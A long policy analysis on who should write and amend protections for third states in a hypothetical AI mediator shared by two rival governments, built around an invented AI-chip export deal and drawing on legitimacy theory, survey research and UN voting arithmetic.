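# Who Should Write and Amend the Protections for Outsiders in an AI Mediator Shared by Two Rival States

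## What would a shared AI mediator be, and why does it matter who writes its protections for outsiders?

A shared AI mediator is an AI system that two rival states, called A and B in the examples below, both use to propose, draft or assess agreements between them. The two governments might ask it for terms on arms, trade or territory that each could accept, or either could give it a draft and ask which clauses the other side could evade. Outsiders are the states and peoples who are affected by these agreements but are not party to them.

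Two rival states may settle a dispute by dividing a market, a sea or a scarce good in a way that suits both of them but harms a third state that had no part in the talks. A mediator that searches only for terms both rivals will accept would give no weight to that harm. It might even be rather good at finding such deals, since rivals often agree most easily when the harm falls on neither of them. Outsider protections are rules in the mediator that stop it from proposing or assisting agreements that harm listed interests of outsiders. The rivals, the outsiders or both together could write these rules and later amend them.

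### The nearest proposals

No AI system exists that two hostile governments trust to draft their treaties. Human mediators are considering AI for much narrower jobs. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds drew on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts and concluded that AI could help translate, sort fragmented information, explore scenarios and monitor an agreement after it is signed. They want the human mediator to stay in charge of all of this, and they recommend starting with a small pilot of a simulation tool.

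*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposes the mechanism closest to that of a shared AI mediator. A treaty-following agent is an AI system that generally carries out its government's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. If A had signed a treaty against cyberattacks on power grids and then ordered its agent to disable B's grid, the agent would compare the order with the treaty and refuse. The article calls such a treaty an AI-guiding treaty, a term that refers mainly to the legal text and secondarily to the institutions around it. Such agents appeal to states because a government whose agents cannot break a treaty makes a more credible promise than one that has only signed it. The scheme depends on solving technical, legal and political problems that the article treats as open, including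 how an agent should interpret its treaty.

A mediator with outsider protections would use the same kind of refusal earlier, while helping to make a treaty, whereas treaty-following agents obey one that already exists. The article expressly leaves aside the use of AI to negotiate or draft treaties. An AI-guiding treaty also mainly reassures its signatories about each other, but outsider protections have to reassure states that signed nothing.

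Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, come closer to a shared mediator in another respect, because they propose a single AI system for two rival governments. They argue that anyone can copy an AI model at almost no cost, so a country in the lead could end the race by sharing its model, except that its rival could never be sure the leader wasn't keeping a better one secret. They propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, with money from both governments, and keeping the merged laboratory ahead of every competitor, so that each side knows it has access to the best system. The laboratory would train one base model and tune it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, roughly equally.

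The proposal contains no protections for third states. Goldstein and Salib write of peace between the two powers that "its only cost is giving up a shot at ruling the world", which counts only the cost to those two powers. They don't discuss how much computing power would remain for everyone else. The two tuned versions would also be awkward in a mediator, because A's version might apply a protection that B's version had lost.

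The United States and China are the obvious candidates for a shared mediator, but their diplomacy has so far produced little beyond talks about AI risks. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for their governments to communicate about AI incidents. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in" that month, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in every major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contained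 this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The dialogue itself seems to have been a separate event. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave its date as 27 November, but it is unknown whether it took place that day or what it produced. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

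### A deal on AI chips

The rest of this report uses an invented case in which states A and B make nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. Each fears that the other will end up using chips in third states, because a data centre abroad can rent computing power to almost anybody. So A and B ask the mediator to draft an agreement that limits sales of AI chips to everyone else. Under the draft, neither state's firms may export chips above a certain performance level, each government reports its export licences to the other every three months, and a breach by one side frees the other from the agreement. The agreement is sound as a bargain between A and B, since both keep their own chips and neither gains an advantage over the other.

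State C makes no chips. It buys 100,000 a year (60,000 from A, 30,000 from B and 10,000 from elsewhere), and its hospitals, universities and weather service depend on them. Under the draft, C's supply falls to 10,000, and C finds out when the two governments announce the deal.

Now suppose that the mediator contains this protection:

> The mediator shall not propose, draft or help complete any term that would cut a non-party state's yearly supply of computing hardware for civilian use by more than a quarter, unless that state has agreed in writing.

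The draft would cut C's supply by nine tenths, so the mediator cannot offer it. A and B may stop there, but more likely they will ask what they could have instead, and the mediator will search for terms it can offer. C has to keep at least 75,000 chips a year. It gets 10,000 from elsewhere, so A and B must together license at least 65,000 for civilian use in C. They could attach conditions, for example that C's data centres rent nothing to either rival's armed forces. Or they could offer C money or guaranteed access to computing power in A and B in exchange for its written agreement. Unlike under the first draft, C either keeps most of its chips or has something to bargain with.

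The protection binds the mediator but not the states, so A and B could still make the original deal without the mediator. A rival's exit option is what it can do if it leaves the shared mediator, such as using its own AI. A protection that makes the mediator much less useful than the exit option will not protect anyone for long.

Present policy offers only an analogy to this case. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These are one rival's measures against the other, and no joint deal against third states is under discussion. Pakistan, a third state, nonetheless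 warned the UN Security Council in September that rules justified by safety could turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, read this as aimed partly at American export controls on chips.

### Four powers over the protections

Even a rule of one sentence leaves a good deal to decide, and the same people need not decide all of it.

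Writing power is the power to set the first text. Whoever holds it decides whether the limit is one quarter or one half, and whether to list river water and fish stocks along with computing hardware. The writer also decides whom the rule protects. The rule above covers a "non-party state", so it leaves out a people living inside B without a state of its own, which has no yearly supply for the mediator to measure and no government that could agree in writing.

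Amending power is the power to change that text later. If the limit rose from one quarter to three quarters, C's supply could fall to 25,000 chips, and A and B would need to license only 15,000. If someone removed computing hardware from the list, C would have no protection. Even well-drafted protections last only until the holders of the amending power change them, so most of the argument about outsider protections is about amendment.

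Whoever has the power to interpret the protections decides what their words mean in a given case. If a university in C runs a computing cluster that does some defence research, someone must decide whether its chips are for civilian use. Someone must also decide whether rented access to a data centre in A counts as "supply", and whether the mediator is helping to complete a draft if A and B bring it a finished one and ask it only to check for loopholes. If any of these questions is answered generously to the rivals, C could lose most of its chips even though the wording stays the same. The mediator would probably give the first answer in most cases, so it matters who can overrule it.

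Finally, somebody has to install the protections in the running system. Engineers might train the model to follow the rule, write the rule into its standing instructions, or add a separate program that screens every draft. Each method can go wrong. A screen that checks only for direct sales from A and B to C would miss a clause that forbids a fourth state to resell chips to C, and a routine software update might remove the screen altogether. The installed protections, meaning those the running system actually applies, may therefore differ from the agreed text. C can read the text but cannot see what is running unless A and B let someone test the system, which they may not want to do. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a "security-transparency tradeoff" in the monitoring of states' AI, in which an inspection thorough enough to show compliance may also expose secrets. A shared mediator would face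 the same problem because it holds both rivals' negotiating positions.

### Control and legitimacy gain

Control is a rival state's assurance that no change it has rejected will bind it. If outsiders hold the amending power, the rivals lose control. For example, a council of outsiders that could amend the text by its own vote might lower the limit on cuts from one quarter to one twentieth over A's objection. A and B would then have to license at least 85,000 chips a year for C, up from 65,000. A might accept that, but the next amendment could add arms sales or military bases to the list of protected interests, and A could not prevent that except by leaving. Even if the outsiders were not hostile, A would have reason to worry because it could not rule out such an amendment.

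If the rivals hold the amending power, outsiders have little reason to rely on the protections. A and B can raise the limit to nine tenths the day before they sign the chip deal. They will be most tempted to amend a protection when it blocks something they both want, which is when C needs it. Disagreement between A and B might sometimes prevent an amendment, but they agree on the chip deal. C can foresee this, so it would be wise to treat the protection as a statement of present intentions and look for another supplier.

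Without credible protections, the rivals also lose their legitimacy gain, which is the benefit they get when such protections lead outsiders to accept their agreements. In the chip case it could be worth a lot, because third states can undermine export limits by reselling chips, and C's customs officers decide how hard to look. Outsiders may also be able to withhold market access. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that middle powers, states of some weight below the great powers, could open their markets only to AI agents that meet certain standards (middle powers issued a declaration of their own in September 2026).

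Real rivals might value control and legitimacy differently. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reports, which is a plain statement of a preference for control. China has courted outsiders. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, even proposed that the November dialogue should give more countries a voice. Such statements are easy to make, however, and none of this shows that Beijing would accept an amendment it had rejected.

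This report tests every arrangement for control and legitimacy gain. A and B have control if neither can be bound by a change it has rejected. A lawyer could usually check this by reading the amendment rule, provided the running system matches the text. There is a legitimacy gain if C has good reason to expect the protection to be in force, and running, on the day when A and B would rather be without it. This gain is a matter of degree and depends partly on what outsiders believe. Control lets a rival block a change but does not help it obtain one, so A could have complete control and still be stuck with a text it dislikes. The dilemma is hardest when one side alone holds the amending power, but that does not mean every way of dividing the power must fail one of the tests.

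## Why might outsiders care who wrote the protections, and not only what they say?

Suppose that two versions of the mediator contain the same chip protection, with its limit of one quarter on cuts to C's supply. In one version A and B wrote it alone, and in the other C helped to write it. C keeps at least 75,000 chips a year under both, so it isn't obvious why C should prefer either. The argument that A and B can win a legitimacy gain by sharing power over the text has four premises:

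1. Outsiders bear some of the effects of the rivals' agreements.
2. Outsiders can resist agreements that they think illegitimate, or refuse to recognise them.
3. Protections reduce this resistance only if outsiders expect them to last.
4. Whether outsiders expect them to last depends on who can amend them.

If all four premises hold, A and B will meet less resistance when they cannot amend the protections as they please. But none of the premises concerns who wrote the protections. A reason to care about that must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the idea that people owe more respect to a rule made by a fair procedure.

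### How well the premises hold

Outsiders are affected by definition, and in the chip case C loses nine tenths of its supply. Existing institutions also impose burdens on people who had no part in their decisions. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, mentions the UN Security Council's sanctions blacklists and the World Trade Organization's policies on patents for essential medicines. Whether being affected gives C a right to a say depends on what philosophers call the all-affected principle.

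The claim that outsiders can resist is the weakest of the four. C could decline to police the resale of chips or help a competitor of A's firms to grow. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, point out that even established organisations can seldom force states to comply and mostly have to win their compliance. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse write that when an organisation lacks public support, states may scale back their involvement, set up alternatives or leave. But C never joined the mediator, so it cannot leave it or withhold its dues. A loss of legitimacy also does not always do damage. Global Policy's *Book Review* of a study of legitimacy crises in international organisations reports that good changes followed as often as bad ones, although criticism from many kinds of audience made cuts in resources more likely. All of this evidence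 concerns organisations with members, and a deal between two states is only analogous to them.

A protection needs to last only about as long as the plans that outsiders base on it, so the premise about lasting protections is too strong. If A and B wanted to buy up a season's grain at once, a protection that lasted for the season would be enough. The chip deal differs because C has to decide now whether to spend years developing another supplier. If C thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that A and B will remove the protection, then by its own estimate the protection has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years. If C thinks the yearly chance is one in fifty, that rises to about 90%, and C might reasonably stay with its present suppliers.

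C's estimate would depend on the rivals' motives, their record and how often they quarrel, as well as on who can amend the protections. But the amendment rule is the only part of the estimate that C can read in advance, and it doesn't change with the two governments' moods. The premise holds if "depends on" means "depends partly on".

### Fair procedure and good results

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of "legitimacy" at the start of their essay. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. The legitimacy gain depends directly on legitimacy in the sociological sense, because C's customs officers will act on what C believes.

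People may hold such a belief because of how an institution works or because of what it achieves. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, call these sources procedure and performance. They trace the distinction to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who contrasted participation by the people with solving problems for the people. If C accepts the mediator because it still has 75,000 chips, C's acceptance is based on performance.

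The procedure for writing a protection matters most when an outsider dislikes the result. Suppose that a bad year for chip factories leads the mediator to propose a cut of exactly a quarter, which the protection allows. C dislikes the cut, so to accept it willingly C needs what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason, a reason to comply with a rule whatever one thinks of its content. Their example is a club whose members have agreed to follow its rules. C is in something like a member's position if it helped to write the limit, but not if A and B wrote it alone, because then C never agreed to anything.

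### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of normative legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is also not enough, because weak ones often cannot realistically refuse and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would require a worldwide political community that doesn't exist. They propose instead a "Complex Standard", which combines the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights with three substantive criteria and requirements about information and revision. They wrote it for bodies such as the WTO, which issue rules and penalize disobedience. The mediator only drafts and assesses, so the standard applies to it by analogy.

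Their point about weak states shows a gap in the chip protection, which allows a deeper cut if C agrees in writing. When A and B make nearly all the advanced chips, C may sign because the alternative is worse, and such a signature gives the cut little legitimacy.

The substantive criteria give mixed results. Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security and subsistence. A mediator that helped A and B divert a river that C's farmers live on would fail this test. The chip deal is harder to condemn, because a worse weather service is a loss but not clearly a violation of anyone's rights. Comparative benefit requires an institution to provide goods that people could not otherwise get, and counts against it if a feasible alternative would do much better. The mediator might pass this test easily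 if only the benefits to A and B count. Integrity requires an institution to follow the procedures and pursue the goals it professes. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, in which more than half the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. A mediator would fail in a similar way if its installed protections had quietly fallen behind the agreed text.

The requirements about information and revision bear most directly on amendment. Buchanan and Keohane don't think accountability alone is enough. They observe that the World Bank has been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A mediator that answers only to A and B has the same defect. Outsiders must be able to find out how an institution works and to contest whom it answers to and by what standards. If the institution persistently withholds that information, outsiders may presume the worst, just as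 a used-car buyer may if the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. C could do the same if A and B refused every test of the running system. Buchanan and Keohane accept, however, that openness can also harm negotiations.

Buchanan and Keohane do not say that outsiders must have a vote, or that legitimacy at present requires everyone affected to take part in evaluating an institution's policies. A and B would therefore have a fair claim to meet much of their standard if they published the protections, gave reasons for each proposed amendment and invited comments, even if they kept the power to amend. The standard also counts against a text that nobody can change, because Buchanan and Keohane expect an institution's goals to develop. That is hard to reconcile with C's wish for lasting protections, unless C needs security only against changes made without its involvement.

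### What survey experiments have found

Dellmuth and colleagues tested whether people care more about procedure or performance by surveying about 5,700 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between September and November 2016. They randomly assigned respondents to a control group or to one of six groups that each read a short favourable description of an international organisation. One description said that the United Nations (UN) holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. All respondents then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The experiment had three rounds, on the UN's work on conflict, the UN's work on climate change and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

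Dellmuth and colleagues pooled the rounds and found that every description raised confidence by a statistically significant amount. The table shows the increases on the 11-point scale.

| Quality | Procedure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Transparent decisions: 0.425 | Better democracy within countries: 0.528 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decisions: 0.460 | Effective problem-solving: 0.368 |
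| Fair | Equal say in decisions: 0.256 | Equal distribution of benefits: 0.383 |

The simple averages, 0.38 for procedure and 0.43 for performance, do not justify ranking one above the other. Equal say comes closest to the question of who writes the protections, and it had the smallest effect. It was not significant in any single round, though the smaller numbers in each of the three rounds made effects harder to detect. In the security round, the closest to a mediator between rivals, only the two democratic qualities had significant effects. Dellmuth and colleagues think that a single favourable sentence probably understates the effect of living with an institution for years. Even so, their results give little support to the idea that an equal say matters most to people. *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, which tested several features of organisations together, found that information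 about procedure and performance had larger effects than information about authority or purpose.

Great-power influence seems to be a separate worry. In *China’s Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) ran a survey experiment in Brazil and France and found that Chinese leadership of the UN lowered its perceived legitimacy. American leadership did too, which they had not expected. They also examined 12,481 projects of 11 UN agencies from 1988 to 2022 and found that China's election to lead an agency had little effect on which countries benefited. People may therefore distrust an organisation because of who runs it, even when its leader has little effect on who benefits. In *Public opinion and international organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025) describe the American effect as weaker than the Chinese one and conclude that perceived capture by great powers can damage legitimacy. They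 also cite research in which special rights for major powers reduced support in other countries, but they call the effects of a country's own influence on its citizens' support "complex". So C's citizens might resent a text written by A and B, but might not be much more supportive of one that C had helped to write.

These surveys show less about governments, because a respondent loses nothing by lowering a score, while a government that defies A may lose 60,000 chips a year. *Domestic Politics and International Organizations* describes how citizens' preferences pass through domestic political institutions before they inform foreign policy, and in some states those preferences may have little effect. Governments also influence what their citizens think. In an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries, *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*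 found that messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views of international organisations more than the organisations' own messages did. C's public may therefore believe what C's government tells it about the mediator.

Citizens are also unlikely to know the amendment rule. Koru and Mutz's five-wave panel survey, which Dellmuth and Tallberg summarise, found that Americans have stable opinions of international organisations but rarely distinguish between them. A foreign ministry employs lawyers to read amendment clauses, so its officials may care more than the public about who can change the protections, and perhaps less about whether the drafting was fair. This is a conjecture, because neither Dellmuth and colleagues' experiment nor Arias and Hulvey's varied the power to amend.

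### Two objections

One objection is that good protections are enough, whoever wrote them. C's hospitals need chips rather than a place on a drafting committee. The survey results fit this view fairly well, since performance raised confidence about as much as procedure did and equal say raised it least.

But C can judge a text only against the deals it can imagine. A and B know what they intend to ask the mediator for, but they may not know as well as C does what its hospitals depend on. Even in good faith, they might write a protection that lists computing hardware but leaves out the repair services without which the hardware stops working after a few years. C would therefore treat who wrote the text as evidence about what it omits, and would be more suspicious of a text by A and B than of the same words from a group that included its own engineers. The objection is still partly right, because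 an outsider that had checked the text thoroughly, and knew that nobody could weaken it, would have little reason left to ask who wrote it.

The other objection is that two superpowers hardly need others' acceptance. In *Will China Fill the UN Leadership Gap?*, Kuo asks what role multilateral institutions have under compacts between great powers, and notes that the UN ended 2025 with $1.6 billion in annual dues unpaid. If the UN, where most outsiders have a seat, cannot collect its dues, A and B may not fear its disapproval. They could also get C to cooperate by threatening its remaining chips, which might be easier for them than granting it a protection.

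How well this argument holds depends on the deal. A and B could each scrap a hundred missiles without help from anyone, but to limit chip exports they would need dozens of states to cooperate for as long as the limits lasted. Threats can secure some of that cooperation, but Buchanan and Keohane point out that a threat may not be credible, and that support based on moral reasons can outlast changes in self-interest. A single small state could still do little. The gain in legitimacy is probably close to nothing for some agreements and large for those that many outsiders have to help enforce.

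### Writing power without amending power

The table below separates the two powers and gives the result for C. Arrangements in which the rivals and outsiders share a power fall between its cells.

| | A and B amend | Outsiders amend |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B write** | C gets what A and B choose to give, and they can take it back. | C may start with a weak text, but A and B cannot weaken it further. |
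| **Outsiders write** | C starts with a strong text, which A and B can weaken when it blocks a deal. | C starts with a strong text, and A and B cannot weaken it. |

Suppose that outsiders write the chip protection and limit cuts to one tenth, so that C would keep at least 90,000 chips a year, but A and B can amend it. Before they sign their deal, A and B raise the limit to nine tenths, and C receives 10,000 chips, the same as with no protection. Suppose instead that A and B write the protection and limit cuts to one half, but only outsiders can amend it. C is then sure of 50,000 chips a year for as long as A and B use the mediator. This is less than the 90,000 set by the first text, but 40,000 more than C would have received once A and B amended that text. C should therefore prefer the second text, even though it is weaker, because A and B cannot change it.

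A and B would therefore gain little by letting C write the protections while keeping the power to amend them. The offer could even backfire. If A and B later changed the text, C's government could easily say that two great powers had overridden C's own words, and *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* found that negative messages have more effect than positive ones.

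Writing the protections helps outsiders somewhat even if they have no power to amend them. If C's engineers put repair services on the list, the list will protect C in every deal except those A and B care about enough to amend it. If the rules require A and B to publish their amendments, C also gets a warning, which might give it time to stockpile chips or rally other states. If A and B had written the list themselves and left out repair services, C would get no warning, because they would have nothing to repeal.

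## Who could speak for the outsiders?

So far C has stood for every outsider. But a mediator's agreements would affect many outside states, and they could hardly all join the drafting, so somebody would have to speak for them.

### Who is affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asked how a democracy could decide who belongs to its electorate. The electorate cannot settle this by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Including people because their interests are affected seems to avoid this problem. Goodin treats shared territory and nationality as rough substitutes for affected interests, since neighbours usually affect each other.

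But whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who decides. The same problem arises with the mediator. Suppose C gets a seat because the first draft of the chip deal would cut its supply, and C secures the limit of one quarter. Within that limit, the mediator then proposes that A and B stop selling chip-making machines abroad. That doesn't reduce C's yearly supply, but it ruins state D's plan to build a factory. D had no seat because nobody expected a deal about machines. If D had had a seat, machines would be on the list, and the mediator might have found a deal that hurt somebody else.

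Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most agendas means practically everybody. He recognises how impractical this is and considers substitutes such as compensating outsiders. A and B can ask the mediator about anything, so his reasoning favours having a very broad body write the general text. Once a draft exists, the people affected are easier to identify. The mediator can estimate which states' supply would fall, and A and B can ask those states for their written agreement.

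Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a claim. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice matters greatly to all four, but none is entitled to a vote on it. Outsider protections partly avoid this objection because they cover only listed interests, so a firm in C that loses a contract when A and B lower their tariffs may have no claim. The drafters of the list still have to decide which losses count.

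Equal votes are also a problem because some outsiders have far more at stake than others. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. With equal votes, C would have no more say over chips than a state that buys none and might willingly trade its vote for something else.

The table compares five possible representatives. Coverage is how many of the affected people a representative speaks for, and authority is whether anyone has to heed it.

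| Candidate | Coverage | Authority | Independence from the rivals | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Nearly all states | Mostly recommendations | Both rivals and their allies vote | Days for a vote, often a year or more for a detailed text |
| Coalition of named states | Its members only | Can commit its members | Depends on who joins | Weeks |
| Blocs with one vote each | Most states, indirectly | Depends on each bloc's mandate | One friendly member may silence a bloc | Slow where blocs need consensus |
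| Expert panel | Can consider anyone, represents nobody | Advice | Good if members are well chosen | Days or weeks once it exists |
| Court | Mainly states | Binding if the rivals accept its jurisdiction | Good | Usually years |

### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly comes closest to Goodin's result, since each of its 193 member states has one vote. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Most other questions need a simple majority. If all 193 members vote for or against, an important question needs 129 votes to pass, so 65 votes against can block it.

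The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries founded in 1964, lists about 134 members. The list includes China, although Beijing describes itself as a supporter of the group rather than a member. It also includes Palestine, which has no vote in the Assembly. That leaves about 133 votes with China and 132 without it, and either total could carry an important question. The other 60 or so UN members include the United States, every other NATO country, Japan and Russia. Even if they all voted together, they would be about five votes short of the 65 needed to block.

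If A were the United States, it would have to persuade some of the group's members to withhold their support in order to stop a text that the whole group wanted. Taking the vote away from both rivals would not change this, because the threshold among the remaining 191 states would be 128 votes and the group would still have 132 without China.

The group does not always vote together or follow China. In March 2022 the Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. China abstained, but at least 80 of the group's members must have voted in favour, because only about 60 states are outside it. Still, the United States would have reason to doubt that the Assembly was neutral between it and China, and the recent votes on AI would add to that doubt.

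The United States and China both began by using the General Assembly to pass their own resolutions on AI. In March 2024 it adopted an American draft on safe and trustworthy AI (resolution 78/265), and in July a Chinese draft on helping countries build AI capacity (78/311), both without a vote. Most of the recorded votes have concerned weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to call for consultations on autonomous weapons (79/62). The United States supported that resolution but voted against a similar one a year later.

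The clearest split came over a scientific panel. In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, again without a vote (79/325). When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. China and most American allies voted in favour. Two-thirds of all members would have been 129, but abstentions and absences do not count, so two-thirds of the votes cast was only 80.

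A rival that dislikes the Assembly's decision can usually ignore it, because the Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations, except on the UN's own budget, membership and elections. The Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, usually by a very large majority, and the embargo is still in force. The Assembly could have more authority over the mediator if A and B agreed by treaty to be bound by its votes. It previously had a stronger role in supervising trust territories.

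Rivals can also influence how other members vote. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the Council. The Council is a different body with binding powers, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that A and B would court whoever spoke for the outsiders. A rival would have to win over dozens of states to block a change in the Assembly, but might need only one or two in a small council.

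The Assembly can act quickly when the question is simple, as when it voted on Ukraine six days after the invasion began. A detailed text takes much longer. World leaders promised the AI panel in September 2024, and the Assembly took 11 months to agree on its terms. A and B may also object that showing a draft deal to 193 governments amounts to publishing it. They might let the Assembly approve the general protections, but they are unlikely to let it examine every draft.

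### Coalitions and blocs

A coalition of willing states already exists, although it has other aims. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders issued a joint declaration. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and the signatories' names. They represent the European Commission and 20 countries, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Ireland, Estonia, Latvia and Moldova. The other nine are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa.

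The leaders made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
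3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability.

None of this deals with bargains between the United States and China at other states' expense. The leaders come closest when they ask that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a request C would certainly support. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration isn't binding and creates no agency.

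Twenty states are easier to gather than 193. Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, only five weeks later. Experts from interested states will next discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. But gathering signatures quickly does not guarantee a quick agreement. Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports an objection from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before.

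The coalition's coverage is poor. Only two of Africa's 54 states signed at the start, and none from Latin America or South Asia. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary written from an Indian point of view, notes that India, Japan, South Korea and Britain also stayed out. It warns that the dialogue between Washington and Beijing could become an effort to set rules for everyone else, but suggests that their competition for markets may limit collusion and give countries such as India some leverage. India has stayed out of both the declaration and China's new AI organisation, so neither group could claim to speak for 1.4 billion of the people a deal might affect.

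The coalition's independence is also doubtful. Twelve of its 20 countries are military allies of the United States, eleven through NATO and Australia by a separate treaty. Beijing could fairly ask whether the coalition would defend outsiders against Washington as firmly as against China. The organisers want both powers to join. If they did, the coalition might gain authority over AI companies, but it could no longer represent outsiders against them both. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer a UN institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open because some governments have reservations about the UN.

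Who takes part also depends on who sends the invitations. Britain, Japan and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in a separate meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France called on 9 November, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Companies might usefully advise on testing a mediator, but they would represent outsiders poorly if one of them had built it or sold AI to A's armed forces.

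A coalition's main strength is that it can commit its own members. If it included C and the states through which traders resell chips, A and B would gain a good deal if it accepted their export limits. Because its influence would come from such commitments, the coalition would tend to speak for outsiders that could withhold valuable cooperation, and it might not invite poorer states to join.

Blocs could represent more of the outsiders without giving each of 193 governments its own vote. The UN already sorts its members into five regional groups for elections, and each group could have one vote. Small states might gain from sharing an approval key. But Africa's 54 states would have the same weight as Eastern Europe's 23, and each group would need its own rule for deciding how to vote. China belongs to the Asia-Pacific group, and the United States attends the Western one as an observer, so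 those two groups would have to exclude them from these votes.

Regional organisations such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are an alternative, with their own offices and procedures. Many decide by consensus, so a single member can block a joint position. In July 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to agree on a closing statement for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, which chaired the meeting and had close ties to China, would not accept wording on the South China Sea. In June 2017 Greece similarly blocked a European Union statement criticising China's human rights record. If C's bloc includes one government that depends on B, that government may prevent the bloc from taking a position on the chip deal.

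### Experts and judges

A standing panel of experts could read a draft in confidence and answer within days, which no large assembly of governments could do. The UN's scientific panel is the nearest model. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. Its work excludes military uses of AI, and the General Assembly asked it for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on the day of the September declaration.

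The panel's sources of information may be a weakness. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from the leading AI laboratories to engage with the panel. Involving them is sensible because they know the most about their systems, but most of these laboratories are American or Chinese, so a panel that assessed the mediator would need its own access to the running system.

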